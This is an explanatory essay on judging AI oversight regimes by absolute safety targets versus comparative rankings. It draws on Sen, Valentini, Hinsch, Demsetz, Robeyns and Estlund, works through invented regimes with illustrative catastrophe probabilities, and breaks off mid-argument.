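# Absolute targets and comparative rankings in judging the safety of AI governance regimes

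## What does it mean to judge an AI oversight regime absolutely or comparatively?

AI governance is the field concerned with the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy artificial intelligence. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, includes in the field the policy and research work that aims to make the technology go well. Governments, companies and international bodies have set up or proposed many governance arrangements, and the people who assess them disagree about what kind of standard to use. Some hold that an assessor must first know what a safe or just arrangement requires and then check whether a given one meets the requirement. Others think it is enough to rank the available arrangements from worse to better and move to a better one where possible.

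Political philosophers have had a similar disagreement. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that theorists should compare real societies instead of describing a perfect one, and several philosophers replied that comparison alone leaves out something theorists need. For AI, the question is whether it is enough to judge a set of rules "safer than the rules we have", or whether at some point we have to judge it "safe".

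### What a governance regime is

An AI governance regime is the set of rules, institutions and enforcement that determines who may build and use AI systems, and on what conditions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* discusses one example, a proposed national regime for tracking and licensing frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) and the critical hardware behind them. If a country adopted such a regime, a company that wanted to train a model above a certain size would apply for a licence. Officials would track sales of specialised chips to find companies that had not applied, and the authority could refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or halt a training run.

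Those three activities match a division that Hood, Rothstein and colleagues proposed for risk regulation in general in *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (1999). They treat a regime as a bundle of "director", "detector" and "effector" activities, carried out by the state and other institutions. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), on a later book by three of the same scholars, calls these activities standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification. The division matters for assessment because two countries with the same statute have different regimes if only one employs inspectors.

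A regime can also become less safe while its text stays the same. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) looks at compute thresholds, which are rules triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act includes such rules. They work well while dangerous capabilities require huge data centres, which are expensive, few in number and hard to hide. If small models acquire the same capabilities, the threshold no longer covers them. An assessor therefore judges the whole regime at a particular time and in particular circumstances.

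### Two forms of judgement

The philosopher Laura Valentini states the difference between absolute and comparative judgements in its barest form. In her reply to Sen, Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice*, writes that one kind of principle begins "Society X is perfectly just iff" and the other "Society X is more just than society Y if (or iff)", where "iff" abbreviates "if and only if". With safety in place of justice, the two forms are:

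- X is safe if and only if ...
- X is safer than Y if and only if ...

An absolute target is a standard that a regime meets or fails regardless of the alternatives. For example, a target might require that the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe under regime X is no higher than 0.5%, and an assessor would examine X alone to judge whether it is met. A comparative ranking orders regimes from better to worse without claiming that any of them is good enough. A ranking might place X above Y because that probability is lower under X, even if both regimes are dreadful or both are excellent.

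Safety professionals use both forms. A slide by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, gives two definitions of safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition is absolute: safety is a state in which aviation risks are reduced to "an acceptable level" and controlled. The other, from a Society for Risk Analysis glossary, defines safety as the opposite of risk, so more of one means less of the other. The slide also has a grid that multiplies three grades of probability by three grades of severity, giving scores from 1 to 9. These scores can rank hazards, but an airline that wants to call its operations safe under the first definition must still decide which scores it will accept.

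Max Boholm, Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson found that the adjectives "safe", "secure" and "risky" often occur in the comparative in everyday language, according to a study abstract in barfblog's *The trouble with meanings of risk, safety and security* (2015). They took this as evidence against reading the words as all-or-nothing terms. The finding shows that safety comes in degrees, but it does not rule out a cut-off, because plenty of words allow both. For example, one glass can be fuller than another, and a glass can also be full.

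An assessor can rank any number of oversight regimes without having a pass mark for them. A pass mark does produce a ranking, but a crude one that places every regime that passes above every regime that fails and does not distinguish between regimes within each group. Valentini similarly notes that a society that achieves perfect justice is more just than one that does not, and that several societies that achieve it are equally just.

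### Three invented regimes

Three hypothetical regimes illustrate the difference between absolute and comparative judgments. The chance of a catastrophe in any given year is 2% under regime A, 1% under regime B and 0.1% under regime C, where a catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause the deaths of at least a million people. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any real law or company.

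From safest to least safe, the regimes are C, B and A. Anyone who accepts the figures must accept this order, even if they disagree about how much risk is tolerable, because it runs from the lowest to the highest probability of the same event. Whether any of the three is acceptable depends on the highest probability that can be tolerated, which the ranking does not provide.

| Highest yearly probability accepted | A (2%) | B (1%) | C (0.1%) |
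|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 1.5% | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 0.5% | unacceptable | unacceptable | acceptable |
| 0.01% | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the verdicts range from "all three will do" to "none will". It also isn't obvious which row a sensible person should pick. C looks very good beside A, but if the yearly probability stays constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century under C is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, compared with about 63% under B and about 87% under A. Someone content with C at 0.1% a year may be less content with the same risk stated as almost one chance in ten over a century.

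The example assumes that the probabilities are known, but in practice they never are. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, objects to defining safety as the inverse of risk because every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and the definition leaves out how good the knowledge behind the estimate is. If the 0.1% for C came from a handful of optimistic experts and the 1% for B from long experience, the order of B and C would be in doubt. Möller's objection is sometimes useful against people who set absolute limits, but it also applies to comparisons.

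### An ideal, a floor and an exit condition

People who ask for an absolute target can mean quite different things by it.

An ideal is a full account of the best or perfectly just arrangement. Sen attacks this kind of target, and he calls a theory that supplies one "transcendental". Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) explains that a transcendental theory describes a situation in which no further improvement in justice is possible.

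A floor is a minimum standard below which a regime is unacceptable, however it compares with others. A limit on risk, such as 1.5% a year, counts as a floor because it sets a minimum for safety. According to *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021), medicine, aviation, rail and workplaces already have risk levels fixed in advance, and such levels seem to suit risks that people face passively, as potential victims. Road traffic has traditionally not had them, on the view that drivers take an active part and accept the risk as it stands, but the chapter argues that road users are mostly passive too. By that criterion, AI catastrophes are a candidate for a floor, since most of the people at risk do not build or direct the AI systems.

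An exit condition is a stated condition for lifting a restriction or ending an effort at improvement. For example, a law might pause the training of very large models until independent testers have confirmed certain safeguards.

A numerical example shows how the three differ. Suppose that no regime could bring the yearly probability below 0.05%, that a government sets its floor at 1.5%, and that it will stop tightening its rules once the probability is under 0.2%. Regime A is unacceptable. Regime B is acceptable, but the government keeps tightening its rules. Regime C meets the exit condition, so the government stops tightening them, although C has twice the risk of the ideal.

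A person can hold any one of these standards without the others. In 1997 Sweden's Parliament adopted an ideal for road safety, the long-term goal that traffic should kill or seriously injure nobody. It did not treat the goal as a floor, since it kept the roads open even though people still died on them (221 in 2019). A minister who rejects every regime above 1.5% has a floor, but needs no opinion about the best possible regime and no plan for when to stop improving. The legislature with the pause has decided only when the pause ends. It has not said whether the world after the pause would be ideal, or how much risk it would accept if the safeguards never came.

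Sen's position shows that someone can reject an ideal and still care how bad things are. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, summarises him as doing without an ideal both in theory and as a goal of action, while wanting to eliminate particular injustices that people can recognise. That comes close to setting a floor but is not quite the same, because a person may work to remove an injustice simply because the world would be better without it, without declaring a level below which a society is unacceptable.

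Valentini defends the ideal by arguing that some conceptions of justice have a cut-off point, beyond which talk of more justice makes no sense. Utilitarianism has none, since total utility can always rise. If justice has such a point, people need to know where it lies to decide whether to change their society or preserve it. This argument works when the stopping point and perfection coincide, but with safety they usually differ. A government may stop at a 0.2% risk because the next reduction costs too much, and it can make that decision by weighing costs, without a description of the perfect regime.

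An absolute standard need not be impossible to meet, though the word "transcendental" can suggest that it is. Valentini points out that Sen uses the word to mean "absolute", that is, non-comparative, and not "beyond human reach". Sen's main target, the philosopher John Rawls, framed his principles for people with limited resources and limited altruism. *Sen's Modest Justice* (2014) adds that a theorist could look for the best arrangement available to "very self-interested, manipulative and undisciplined creatures". An ideal AI regime for companies that hide training runs would include inspectors, and might still leave a yearly risk of 0.05%. The same paper suggests that theories drift towards distant possibilities when they assume that everybody will comply fully with what justice requires. The aviation definition doesn't assume full compliance or require zero risk, only a level of risk that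 somebody has judged acceptable.

An absolute standard also doesn't have to prescribe one set of institutions. In Valentini's example, a society full of racial prejudice may need affirmative action to achieve fair equality of opportunity, while the same policy would violate that principle in a society without prejudice. Similarly, two countries could both meet a limit of 0.5%, one by licensing developers and the other by quite different means.

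### Safety and justice

Judging a regime's safety means asking how likely severe harm is under it, while judging its justice means asking who decides, who bears the risks and who receives the gains. Definitions of good governance often combine the two. Dafoe (2019) says in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* that good governance is usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive, but a regime could be effective without being inclusive. Kembery treats mitigating harm effectively and doing so ethically as separate priorities.

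Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a way to examine the second matter. The analyst identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who makes the decisions, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. One person can hold several roles, and the head of an AI company may hold all three. At the other extreme, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but bears her share of the risk from it. They argue that fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

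In a fuller version of the invented example, C owes its low figure to a single world authority that watches every large computer and answers to nobody. Bostrom and colleagues mention a world order with one supreme decision-making agency, and intensive global surveillance, among the measures that might be needed to avert a catastrophe. B is a licensing system under elected legislatures, with a fund that shares the gains from AI worldwide. A is a very light regime that the world's population chose in a fair vote, with the same fund. C is the safest but has the weakest claim to be just, at least in who decides, while A does well on justice but has twenty times C's yearly risk. Kembery raises a milder version of the worry about C when he warns that over-regulation could centralise power in some actors and entrench their values.

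The two judgements are distinct but overlap. A move from B to C cuts the girl's yearly exposure from 1% to 0.1%, which also counts in C's favour on justice, since justice includes who bears the risks. People who agree on these probabilities can still disagree about whether the lower risk outweighs her loss of any say in the matter, because they hold different values. Bostrom and colleagues try to make progress without settling this dispute or defending one normative standard. They ask in which direction the prospect of superintelligent AI should move people from whatever position they already hold, for example towards giving more weight to compensation for those exposed to risk.

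Regimes can be judged absolutely or comparatively on justice as well as on safety. An assessor can say that B is more just than C, or that C is unjust and therefore unacceptable. An assessor who rejects C as unjust, and also rejects any regime with a yearly risk above 0.5%, will find none of the three acceptable but can still rank them by safety in the order C, B, A.

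## Can one regime be called better than another without knowing the best?

Regime B, with a yearly catastrophe risk of 1%, is safer than regime A, with 2%. An assessor can see this without knowing about regime C or having a view on how low the risk could go. Sen thinks judgements about justice can work the same way. Several of his critics find such examples too easy. They think an assessor who has to choose the measure, or combine several, already relies on some idea of the best.

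### Sen's case for comparison

Sen made his case in a 2006 article, "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?", in a lecture printed as *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2008), and in the 2009 book. In the lecture, he complains that political philosophers have spent most, and sometimes all, of their effort on describing a perfectly just society.

The book calls the two camps "transcendental institutionalism" and "realization-focused comparison". The first is the search for perfectly just institutions, and the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2011), in *Ideal Justice and Rational Dissent*, reports that Sen places Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Kant and Rawls in this camp. The second compares societies as people actually live in them, and its main figures include Adam Smith, Condorcet, Marx and Mill. These names combine two contrasts, one between perfect and better and the other between institutions and lives.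 But a comparison can also focus on institutions, for example by comparing two statutes clause by clause without asking how people fare under either. The contrast between institutions and lives causes less trouble for AI oversight because a regime already includes its enforcement, which leaves the contrast between perfect and better.

Sen's main political example compares the United States as it was, with more than 40 million people uninsured, to an imagined United States where everybody has health insurance and every other problem remains. Neither country is perfectly just, so someone whose only standard is perfection has to call both "not just", but hardly anyone would call them equally just. In the 2006 article, as Valentini quotes it, Sen makes the same point about abolishing slavery, hunger and illiteracy, which would advance justice but still leave a society far from perfect.

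The insurance example shows that perfection is too coarse a standard for most decisions, but not that people can compare options without an ideal in the background. Sen argues for that second claim using paintings and mountains. Someone who prefers a Picasso to a Dali doesn't need to identify the perfect picture first. Sen anticipates the reply that perhaps nobody has an idea of the perfect picture, whereas philosophers do have ideas of the perfect society. So he turns to mountains, where everyone knows which is the highest. Knowing that it is Everest doesn't help someone find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley, because that requires measuring those two mountains.

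### Why an ideal does not produce a ranking

Sen also holds that an ideal is not sufficient for comparing societies. He argues in the lecture that we cannot rank them by how far each falls short of the ideal, because they fall short in different fields, such as liberty and the distribution of goods, they can do so in several ways within each field, and people can weigh the failures differently.

Suppose everyone agrees that the ideal licensing regime would have no risk of catastrophe and would never wrongly refuse a licence. Regime D has a yearly risk of 0.1% and 30 wrongful refusals a year, while regime E has a yearly risk of 0.5% and 10 wrongful refusals. To add up each regime's shortfalls from this ideal, an assessor must decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as 0.1 percentage points of risk.

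| Refusals as bad as 0.1 points of risk | D's distance from the ideal | E's distance from the ideal | Closer to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 20 | E |
| 5 | 35 | 35 | tie |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | D |

The ideal is the same in every row, but the order of D and E reverses.

In the book's wine example, which Hinsch retells, a person who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is physically closer to red. Similarly, a partial copy of an ideal oversight regime can be worse than a regime that resembles the ideal less. Suppose the ideal has competent inspectors and protects companies from lawsuits over any model the inspectors have cleared. A country that adopts the legal protection but hires inspectors who approve every model may well be worse off than a country with neither inspectors nor protection, where companies at least fear lawsuits.

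Hinsch replies that the mixture seems close to red wine only to someone who considers colour and chemistry but ignores taste. Similarly, staying ashore is better than swimming three quarters of the way across the Channel and drowning, but it also resembles a successful crossing in the respect that matters most, since the swimmer survives. He argues that once an evaluator has fixed the criteria and their weights, whichever option is closer to the ideal overall is also better. This is right, but the ideal does not supply the weights. Hinsch accepts that an ideal cannot settle a choice between imperfect options without further information and evaluation. He compares it to a cookbook, which is useful though neither necessary nor sufficient for a good meal. Sen's argument therefore does not show that ideals are useless.

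In the book's best-known example, three children each claim a flute: Anne because she is the only one who can play it, Bob because he is the only one with no toys, and Carla because she made it. Each claim rests on a serious principle, whether making good use of things, meeting need, or letting people keep what they make. Sen uses the case to argue that there may be no ideal that everybody would have to accept, since any ranking of the principles is open to reasonable objection.

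Hinsch argues that if nobody can reconcile the claims, reasonable people can contest every solution, including the imperfect ones. If shared criteria do reconcile them, he adds, those criteria will also identify an ideal solution. But people may agree on only part of a ranking. Suppose a fourth child, Dan, can't play, has plenty of toys and had no part in making the flute. None of the three principles ranks Dan above any of the other children, and each ranks one of them above him. Everyone can then agree that Dan is the worst choice while still disagreeing about the best. Sen considers this kind of partial ranking sufficient for much of practical life.

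Hinsch has another, stronger reply to the flute example. The flute can't be divided, and the children's abilities and possessions are already fixed. Rawls's theory is about a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, economy and schools, which shape what people can do and what they may claim. A conflict over one flute therefore does not prove that people must disagree about ideal institutions. Still, the choice between regime C's safe but unaccountable authority and regime B's elected legislatures is a choice between institutions, and it looks no easier than the choice between Anne and Bob.

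### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

Four decades before Sen's book, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) made a related argument in *Information and Efficiency*, where he criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach to public policy. In a passage that Conversable Economist (2021) reproduces, he described people who compare an existing institution with an ideal norm, find a discrepancy and conclude that the institution is inefficient. He recommended a "comparative institution" approach, in which the choice is between real alternatives.

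His target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that free enterprise invests too little in invention, and that the government or another body not run for profit should therefore finance research. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic chapter from a free-market think tank, goes through the three fallacies that Demsetz found in the nirvana approach:

- The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to conclude that government would do better after examining only the market. The chapter compares this to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to the other, unseen.
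- The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore the cost of improvement. Arrow called the market's handling of risk non-optimal because some contracts for shifting risk did not exist. Demsetz replied that such contracts may cost more than they are worth, and that nobody calls a mine inefficient for leaving expensive ore in the ground.
- The "people could be different" fallacy is to treat ordinary human traits as defects of an institution. People dislike risk, and they take less care once they have insurance, whichever institution they live under.

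According to Econlib's biography of Demsetz, he conceded that an ideal intervention might improve matters but objected that Arrow had not shown that an actual one would.

The same complaint applies to many arguments about AI oversight. A critic who lists the failures of companies' voluntary safety policies must also consider a licensing agency's likely staff, budget and exposure to lobbying before concluding that the agency would do better. Likewise, a company that lists the failures of public agencies has not made a case for regulating itself. The Fraser Institute's chapter makes this mistake when it takes the existence of rice subsidies as evidence that the government sector is inefficient. Demsetz's own test would require the chapter to name a real alternative to that sector and show that it does better.

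Demsetz rejects less than Sen does. He allows someone to compare institutions by measuring how far each real option diverges from an ideal norm and choosing the one that diverges least. He objects to treating the ideal as one of the options. His method is hard to apply to regimes D and E, because which of them diverges less depends on the weights. Economists can often avoid this difficulty by converting every loss into money. To do the same, people who assess AI oversight would have to put a price on a risk of mass death and on a loss of political control, and they have no agreed way to do it.

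### Do shared criteria amount to an ideal?

Hinsch's main objection is that anyone who can give reasons for ranking two institutions can, in principle, also describe the best one. We can identify a mountain by pointing to it, but we can identify a just institution only by listing the features that make it just. An assessor who ranks imperfect institutions must apply the same list to all of them, and an institution with every feature on the list would be the ideal.

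Sen gives the example of comparing mountains by height. Height ranks any two mountains, but no mountain could have "full" height, because height has no upper limit. Everest is only the highest mountain that happens to exist. A criterion can therefore rank every pair of options without describing an ideal.

Yearly risk is more favourable to Hinsch because it has an end point at zero. Anyone who ranks regimes by risk knows that a regime with no risk would come first. But knowing this doesn't tell an assessor what laws, inspectors or courts that regime would have, or whether the lowest attainable risk is 0.05% or 0.5%. Sen denies that we need a full account of the best arrangement, and knowing that zero risk is best doesn't provide one.

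Suppose that a second assessor of regimes D and E uses the same weights as the first but thinks even the ideal regime would have a risk of 0.05% and five wrongful refusals a year. If 10 refusals are as bad as 0.1 points of risk, both distances fall by 10, to 30 for D and 50 for E. D is still closer, so the two assessors agree about the ranking despite having different ideals. The people in the table disagreed about the ranking even though they shared an ideal, so in this example, at least, the weights determine the order.

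Hinsch's objection is stronger when the right amount of something lies in the middle. Suppose an assessor judges regimes by the share of licence applications they refuse, and one regime refuses 10% while another refuses 30%. The first regime is better if the right share is 12%, but the second is better if it is 28%. The assessor therefore can't rank them without knowing at least whether the right share is above or below 20%. Assessors can sometimes avoid this problem by counting the dangerous models each regime licenses and the harmless ones it refuses, since fewer of either is always better. When they can't observe those errors, it is hard to rank the regimes without some idea of what is best.

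In a footnote, Hinsch concedes that criteria may be enough for some choices between imperfect options without determining an ideal. This brings his position close to Sen's, since Sen never claims to rank societies without criteria. Hinsch needs only "some understanding" of what ideal justice requires, which is much less than a blueprint. Shared criteria do amount to an ideal if they cover everything relevant, have fixed weights and have an upper limit. Even then, people can use them to compare options before working out the ideal.

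Ege, Igersheim and Le Chapelain (2016), in *Transcendental vs. comparative approaches to justice*, go further than Hinsch and argue that a comparative approach cannot exist without a transcendental dimension. Their earlier version, *Transcendental vs. Comparative Approaches to Justice* (2012), is milder. It examines Condorcet, Rawls and Sen and concludes that none of them belongs to only one tradition. It also proposes to reconcile the traditions through "metaranking", an idea Sen developed in the 1970s. A metaranking is a ranking of rankings. For example, it might order, from most to least moral, the different ways a person could rank a set of options.

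*Par-delà le transcendantal et le comparatif. Deux arguments*, a companion article by Ege, Igersheim and Le Chapelain, argues that Sen needs elements he himself classes as transcendental in order to use two of his own tools: Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter, and capability, meaning what a person is actually able to do or be. Valentini finds a similar commitment in his appeal to open public reasoning. Sen wants to hear from people everywhere, including those who think women are inferior to men, and she suspects this is because he already believes in the moral equality of persons, a belief he could not give up if the discussion went against it.

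These arguments make it plausible that Sen has fixed commitments, but a fixed commitment is not a description of the best society. An assessor may refuse to give up the premise that every person's death counts equally and still have no idea what the best AI regime would look like. The metaranking doesn't describe the best regime either, because its top item is a ranking, such as "C, B, A". If "transcendental" covers any premise that the assessor will not give up, then comparison probably does need something transcendental, but this does not refute Sen's own claim, which was about perfect societies.

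### Obvious comparisons and hard ones

Valentini raises a different objection to Sen. She agrees that nobody needs an account of perfect justice to see that a society with arbitrary arrests is less just than one without them, other things being equal, but she argues that nobody needs any other theory to see it either. If anything, we use such judgements to test theories, since we would reject a theory that permitted torturing children. So if Sen's examples showed that ideal theories are redundant, they would show that comparative theories are redundant too.

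She thinks people need theories for cases where intuitions are shaky or conflict. She asks whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is more unjust than one where some live in destitution. She also asks how to rank a society with the death penalty against one that has abolished it and has far more serious crime. To answer, people must work out general principles and rank them by importance, which she thinks gradually produces a picture of what justice requires.

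Rawls's theory shows how an absolute theory can help with comparison. Rawls gives basic liberties priority over fair equality of opportunity, and both priority over his "difference principle", which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Anyone who accepts this order can rank a society that violates basic liberties below one that respects them, however unequal the second is. The difference principle also ranks societies directly, by how well their worst-off members do, and Valentini notes that Sen admits this. The theory doesn't provide a way to trade one basic liberty against another.

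Regimes B and C are a hard case in Valentini's sense, because C is safer and B is more accountable. An assessor who always puts safety first will choose C, and one who always puts accountability first will choose B. Valentini is right that examining the two regimes does not settle which is better and that a general principle would. But that principle is an order of priority between safety and accountability. Both assessors could agree that the ideal regime is perfectly safe and fully accountable and still disagree about B and C.

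In her Crooked Timber essay, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns gives three arguments against what she calls Sen's "Redundancy Claim", that ideal theories are unnecessary for choosing how to advance justice. Her first argument, which resembles Valentini's, compares two welfare states. One has many badly paid jobs and little social protection, while the other has decent wages and benefits but more long-term unemployment. People who argue about which is more just appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity. Neither country fully achieves equality of opportunity, so, as with Rawls, these principles help only if they cover degrees of unfairness.

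Robeyns's second argument concerns injustices that many people deny. In countries with decades of feminist reform, many citizens believe that men and women already have full justice. Robeyns holds that to assess this belief we need principles that specify when a society is just between the sexes. We do seem to need them to confirm the belief, but an opponent can refute it by identifying one change that would make the society more just. Similarly, one workable improvement refutes a company's claim that its safeguards could not be better.

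The third argument is about paths. Robeyns scores situations on a scale where 100 is full justice. A society at 50 can move to 70 or to 55. From 70 it can later reach 80 at best, but from 55 it can reach 95, and it can't switch from the first path to the second. A reformer who compares only 70 with 55 will choose the worse path. Robeyns concludes that reformers need a vision of the ultimate goal. In her example, however, a reformer who knows the paths can choose correctly by comparing 95 with 80, without knowing what a society at 100 would be like. The example doesn't settle whether people would discover such paths without a distant goal, a question that also underlies Hinsch's worry that reformers might get stuck on a local peak.

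The transcendental principles Robeyns asks for are much less demanding than what Sen attacks. They may be vague, they may cover a single domain such as gender, and there may be several that must be weighed against each other. Most people who compare regimes could admit to having principles like that.

### From redundancy to research priorities

Robeyns rejects the Redundancy Claim but accepts a weaker "Priorities Claim" that theorists of justice should spend less time on perfect justice and more on changes that would reduce injustice. She argues that refinements of ideal theory have high status in academic philosophy, even when they have little further practical value, and that work with policy scholars has low status. Chris Bertram objected in the comments on Crooked Timber that Rawls and his followers are already practical, if abstract. He also expected philosophers who moved into policy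 work to soon return to abstract questions, because people would ask them to justify the values behind the policies. Both could be right, since a field can need abstract principles and still have too many people refining them.

A version of this argument reached AI research in 2020 through the study of algorithmic fairness, where researchers try to keep machine-learning systems from treating groups unjustly when banks, employers or courts use them to make decisions. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) drew on Sen's 2006 article, among other works, and argued that most of this research was ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers would start from a picture of a fair world, such as one where race makes no difference to who gets a loan. They would turn that picture into a formula for how far a system departs from equal treatment, then adjust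 the system to reduce the departure.

Fazelpour and Lipton found the weaknesses one would expect from Sen's argument. The ideal did not determine how to measure distance from it. "Race should make no difference" can mean that decisions show no statistical association with race, or that race has no causal effect on them, and the same system can pass under one reading and fail under the other. As in the wine example, moving closer to the ideal could also do harm. They take an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which someone whose ideal is a race-blind society concludes that affirmative action should end. If past discrimination still holds people back, ending affirmative action may block a remedy while making the rules look more like the ideal.

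They would keep ideals but, following Anderson, treat each one as a hypothesis about how to solve an identified problem, and revise it if it fails in practice. They would begin with an actual complaint, look for its cause and ask who has a duty to act. An AI regulator working this way might start with a particular failure, such as a dangerous model that passed its tests, and ask which rule or office let it through.

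One of their criticisms does not count against Sen, because it concerns a different kind of comparison. The fairness metrics compare one person or group with another under the same system, while Sen compares one whole arrangement with another. They imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant regardless of the facts. The judge satisfies a metric that compares groups, because all groups are treated alike, yet has wronged many of the defendants. Sen could easily rank a court that considers each case above a court with this judge. The example shows that whoever ranks the courts must include individual rights among the criteria, along with equality between groups.

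Later that year, *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (Estrada, 2020) extended the criticism from fairness metrics to AI ethics as a whole. Estrada relied less on Sen than on the philosopher Charles Mills, who had described ideal theory as an ideology that leads theorists to neglect actual oppression. Estrada offered several reasons why the field might be drawn to ideals. Its members come from many disciplines and can agree that fairness is a virtue more easily than they can decide what it requires in a real case. Much of their funding also comes from the industry they study, which abstract ideals rarely threaten. In this short workshop paper, Estrada argues from the structure of the field and personal experience, without measuring how much of the research fits the description. The criticism is closer to Robeyns's Priorities Claim than to the Redundancy Claim, since Estrada grants that idealisations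 can be useful.

Estrada suggested a similar analysis for transparency, accountability and explainability, which are other common aims in AI governance. An analysis of transparency might start from the ideal that everyone can inspect everything about a powerful model. A law that makes companies publish the model's full parameters comes closer to that ideal than a law that gives access only to independent inspectors. Whether it is also the better law depends on who would use the published model and for what, and an assessor can investigate that without first defining perfect transparency.

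## What does a ranking leave out?

An assessor who has ranked the invented regimes C, B, A from safest to least safe can pick the safest of the three. But the ranking doesn't show how far apart they are in safety, or whether even C is safe. In *Just and Juster*, the philosopher David Estlund (2016) asks what political philosophers would lose if they kept the word "juster" and gave up "just". He concludes that people could still choose between societies, but would lose much of what helps them work out which is juster.

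### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Estlund's argument depends on how much information a scale contains. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes each allows to its numbers. A statistic is appropriate for a scale only if it still holds after those changes, and the same test works for ordinary statements.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, as in Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals. Geologists give talc a 1 and diamond a 10, but any other increasing numbers would preserve the order, so the numbers don't show that diamond is ten times as hard as talc.

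An interval scale also lets people compare differences. With calendar dates, for example, the gap between 1900 and 2000 is twice the gap between 1950 and 2000, but the year 2000 is not "twice" the year 1000, because the starting point of a calendar is a convention. Stevens also uses Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures as examples, but Estlund finds these confusing because temperature has a real zero, which the Kelvin scale uses.

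A ratio scale has a real zero, as length and weight do. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or feet.

The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who rely on these categories ignore old criticisms of them and decades of progress in data analysis. The categories are still a useful check on what conclusions a set of numbers can support. For example, Transportstyrelsen's grid multiplies probability grades by severity grades. An unlikely disaster scores 1 × 3 = 3 and a middling hazard scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the middling hazard looks worse. But if the severity grades record only an order, the agency could just as well number them 1, 2 and 10, and the disaster would then score 10 while the middling hazard still scored 4.

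Estlund lists the judgements about justice that become meaningless as a scale gets poorer. A similar list for safety looks like this:

| Judgement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "C is safer than B" | an order |
| "C is much safer than A", "B is nearly as safe as C" | differences that can be compared |
| "C has a tenth of B's risk" | a real zero |
| "A is unsafe", "A is gravely unsafe", "B is nearly safe" | a line where safety begins |

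Estlund treats the line between just and unjust as the zero point of the scale of justice, so the last two rows are the same for him. They differ for safety because a regime can have some risk and still be safe enough.

### When is the safer regime worth a gamble?

Estlund uses an example about political corruption to show that a ranking leaves out how much better one option is than another. Suppose that Supreme Court judges are using a loophole to accept lucrative gifts from parties to their cases, and a reformer must choose between trying to close it and working on another reform that is certain to succeed. If closing the loophole would improve justice twice as much as the other reform, a 50% chance of closing it is as good as the certainty of the other reform. The reformer can't make this comparison knowing only which outcome is juster.

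A country has regime A, with a yearly catastrophe risk of 2%. An advocacy group can campaign for B, which the legislature is certain to adopt, or for C, which it may reject, leaving A in place. B would cut the yearly risk by 1.0 percentage point, and C would cut it by 1.9. If C's chance of adoption is p, campaigning for C cuts the risk by 1.9 × p points on average, which is more than B's 1.0 only if p is above 1.0 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%.

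The order C, B, A doesn't determine that figure. In the table below, A's risk stays at 2% and C's at 0.1%, while B's varies.

| Yearly risk under B | Points removed by moving from A to B | Chance of adoption that C needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 53% |
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 95% |

The ranking is the same in all three rows, but an advocate who gives C a 40% chance should campaign for C in the top row and for B in the other two.

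The group also needs to know what happens if it loses. Suppose that after rejecting C, the legislature would still adopt B half the time. The campaign for C then removes 1.9 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) points on average, and C needs only about a 36% chance of adoption.

Rough figures are often enough. If C has a one in five chance of being adopted and defeat would leave A in place, C is the better choice only if it removes more than five times as much risk as B. An advocate who thinks it removes two or three times as much should campaign for B without refining the estimate. Estlund also stresses that his point isn't about precision. A ranking can't express the size of a difference, even one as rough as "many times better".

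Economists have often ranked people's preferences without measuring how strong they are, because they doubt that anyone can measure another person's satisfaction. Estlund argues that this obstacle doesn't arise for justice, which is not a state of anybody's mind. People who assess AI oversight face a different obstacle because they have little experience of catastrophes from which to estimate how much safer one regime is than another. Experts might agree that licensing is safer than no licensing but have no idea how much safer, and then they couldn't say whether the group should gamble on C.

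### Does choosing require a line?

The 53% figure does not depend on whether any of the regimes is safe. Suppose a source that no oversight can affect adds one percentage point of yearly risk to each regime, making the risks 3%, 2% and 1.1%. The differences between them are unchanged, so C still needs a 53% chance. But C no longer has a tenth of B's risk, and a government that accepts at most 1.5% yearly risk must now reject B, which it would previously have accepted.

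Estlund calls the claim that comparisons are enough for choosing "the sufficiency of comparisons". He thinks there is a strong case for it and grants it for the sake of argument. He then considers an argument that he will reject:

1. Theorists should work in whatever ways best help people make rational social choices.
2. Comparisons are sufficient for rational choice.
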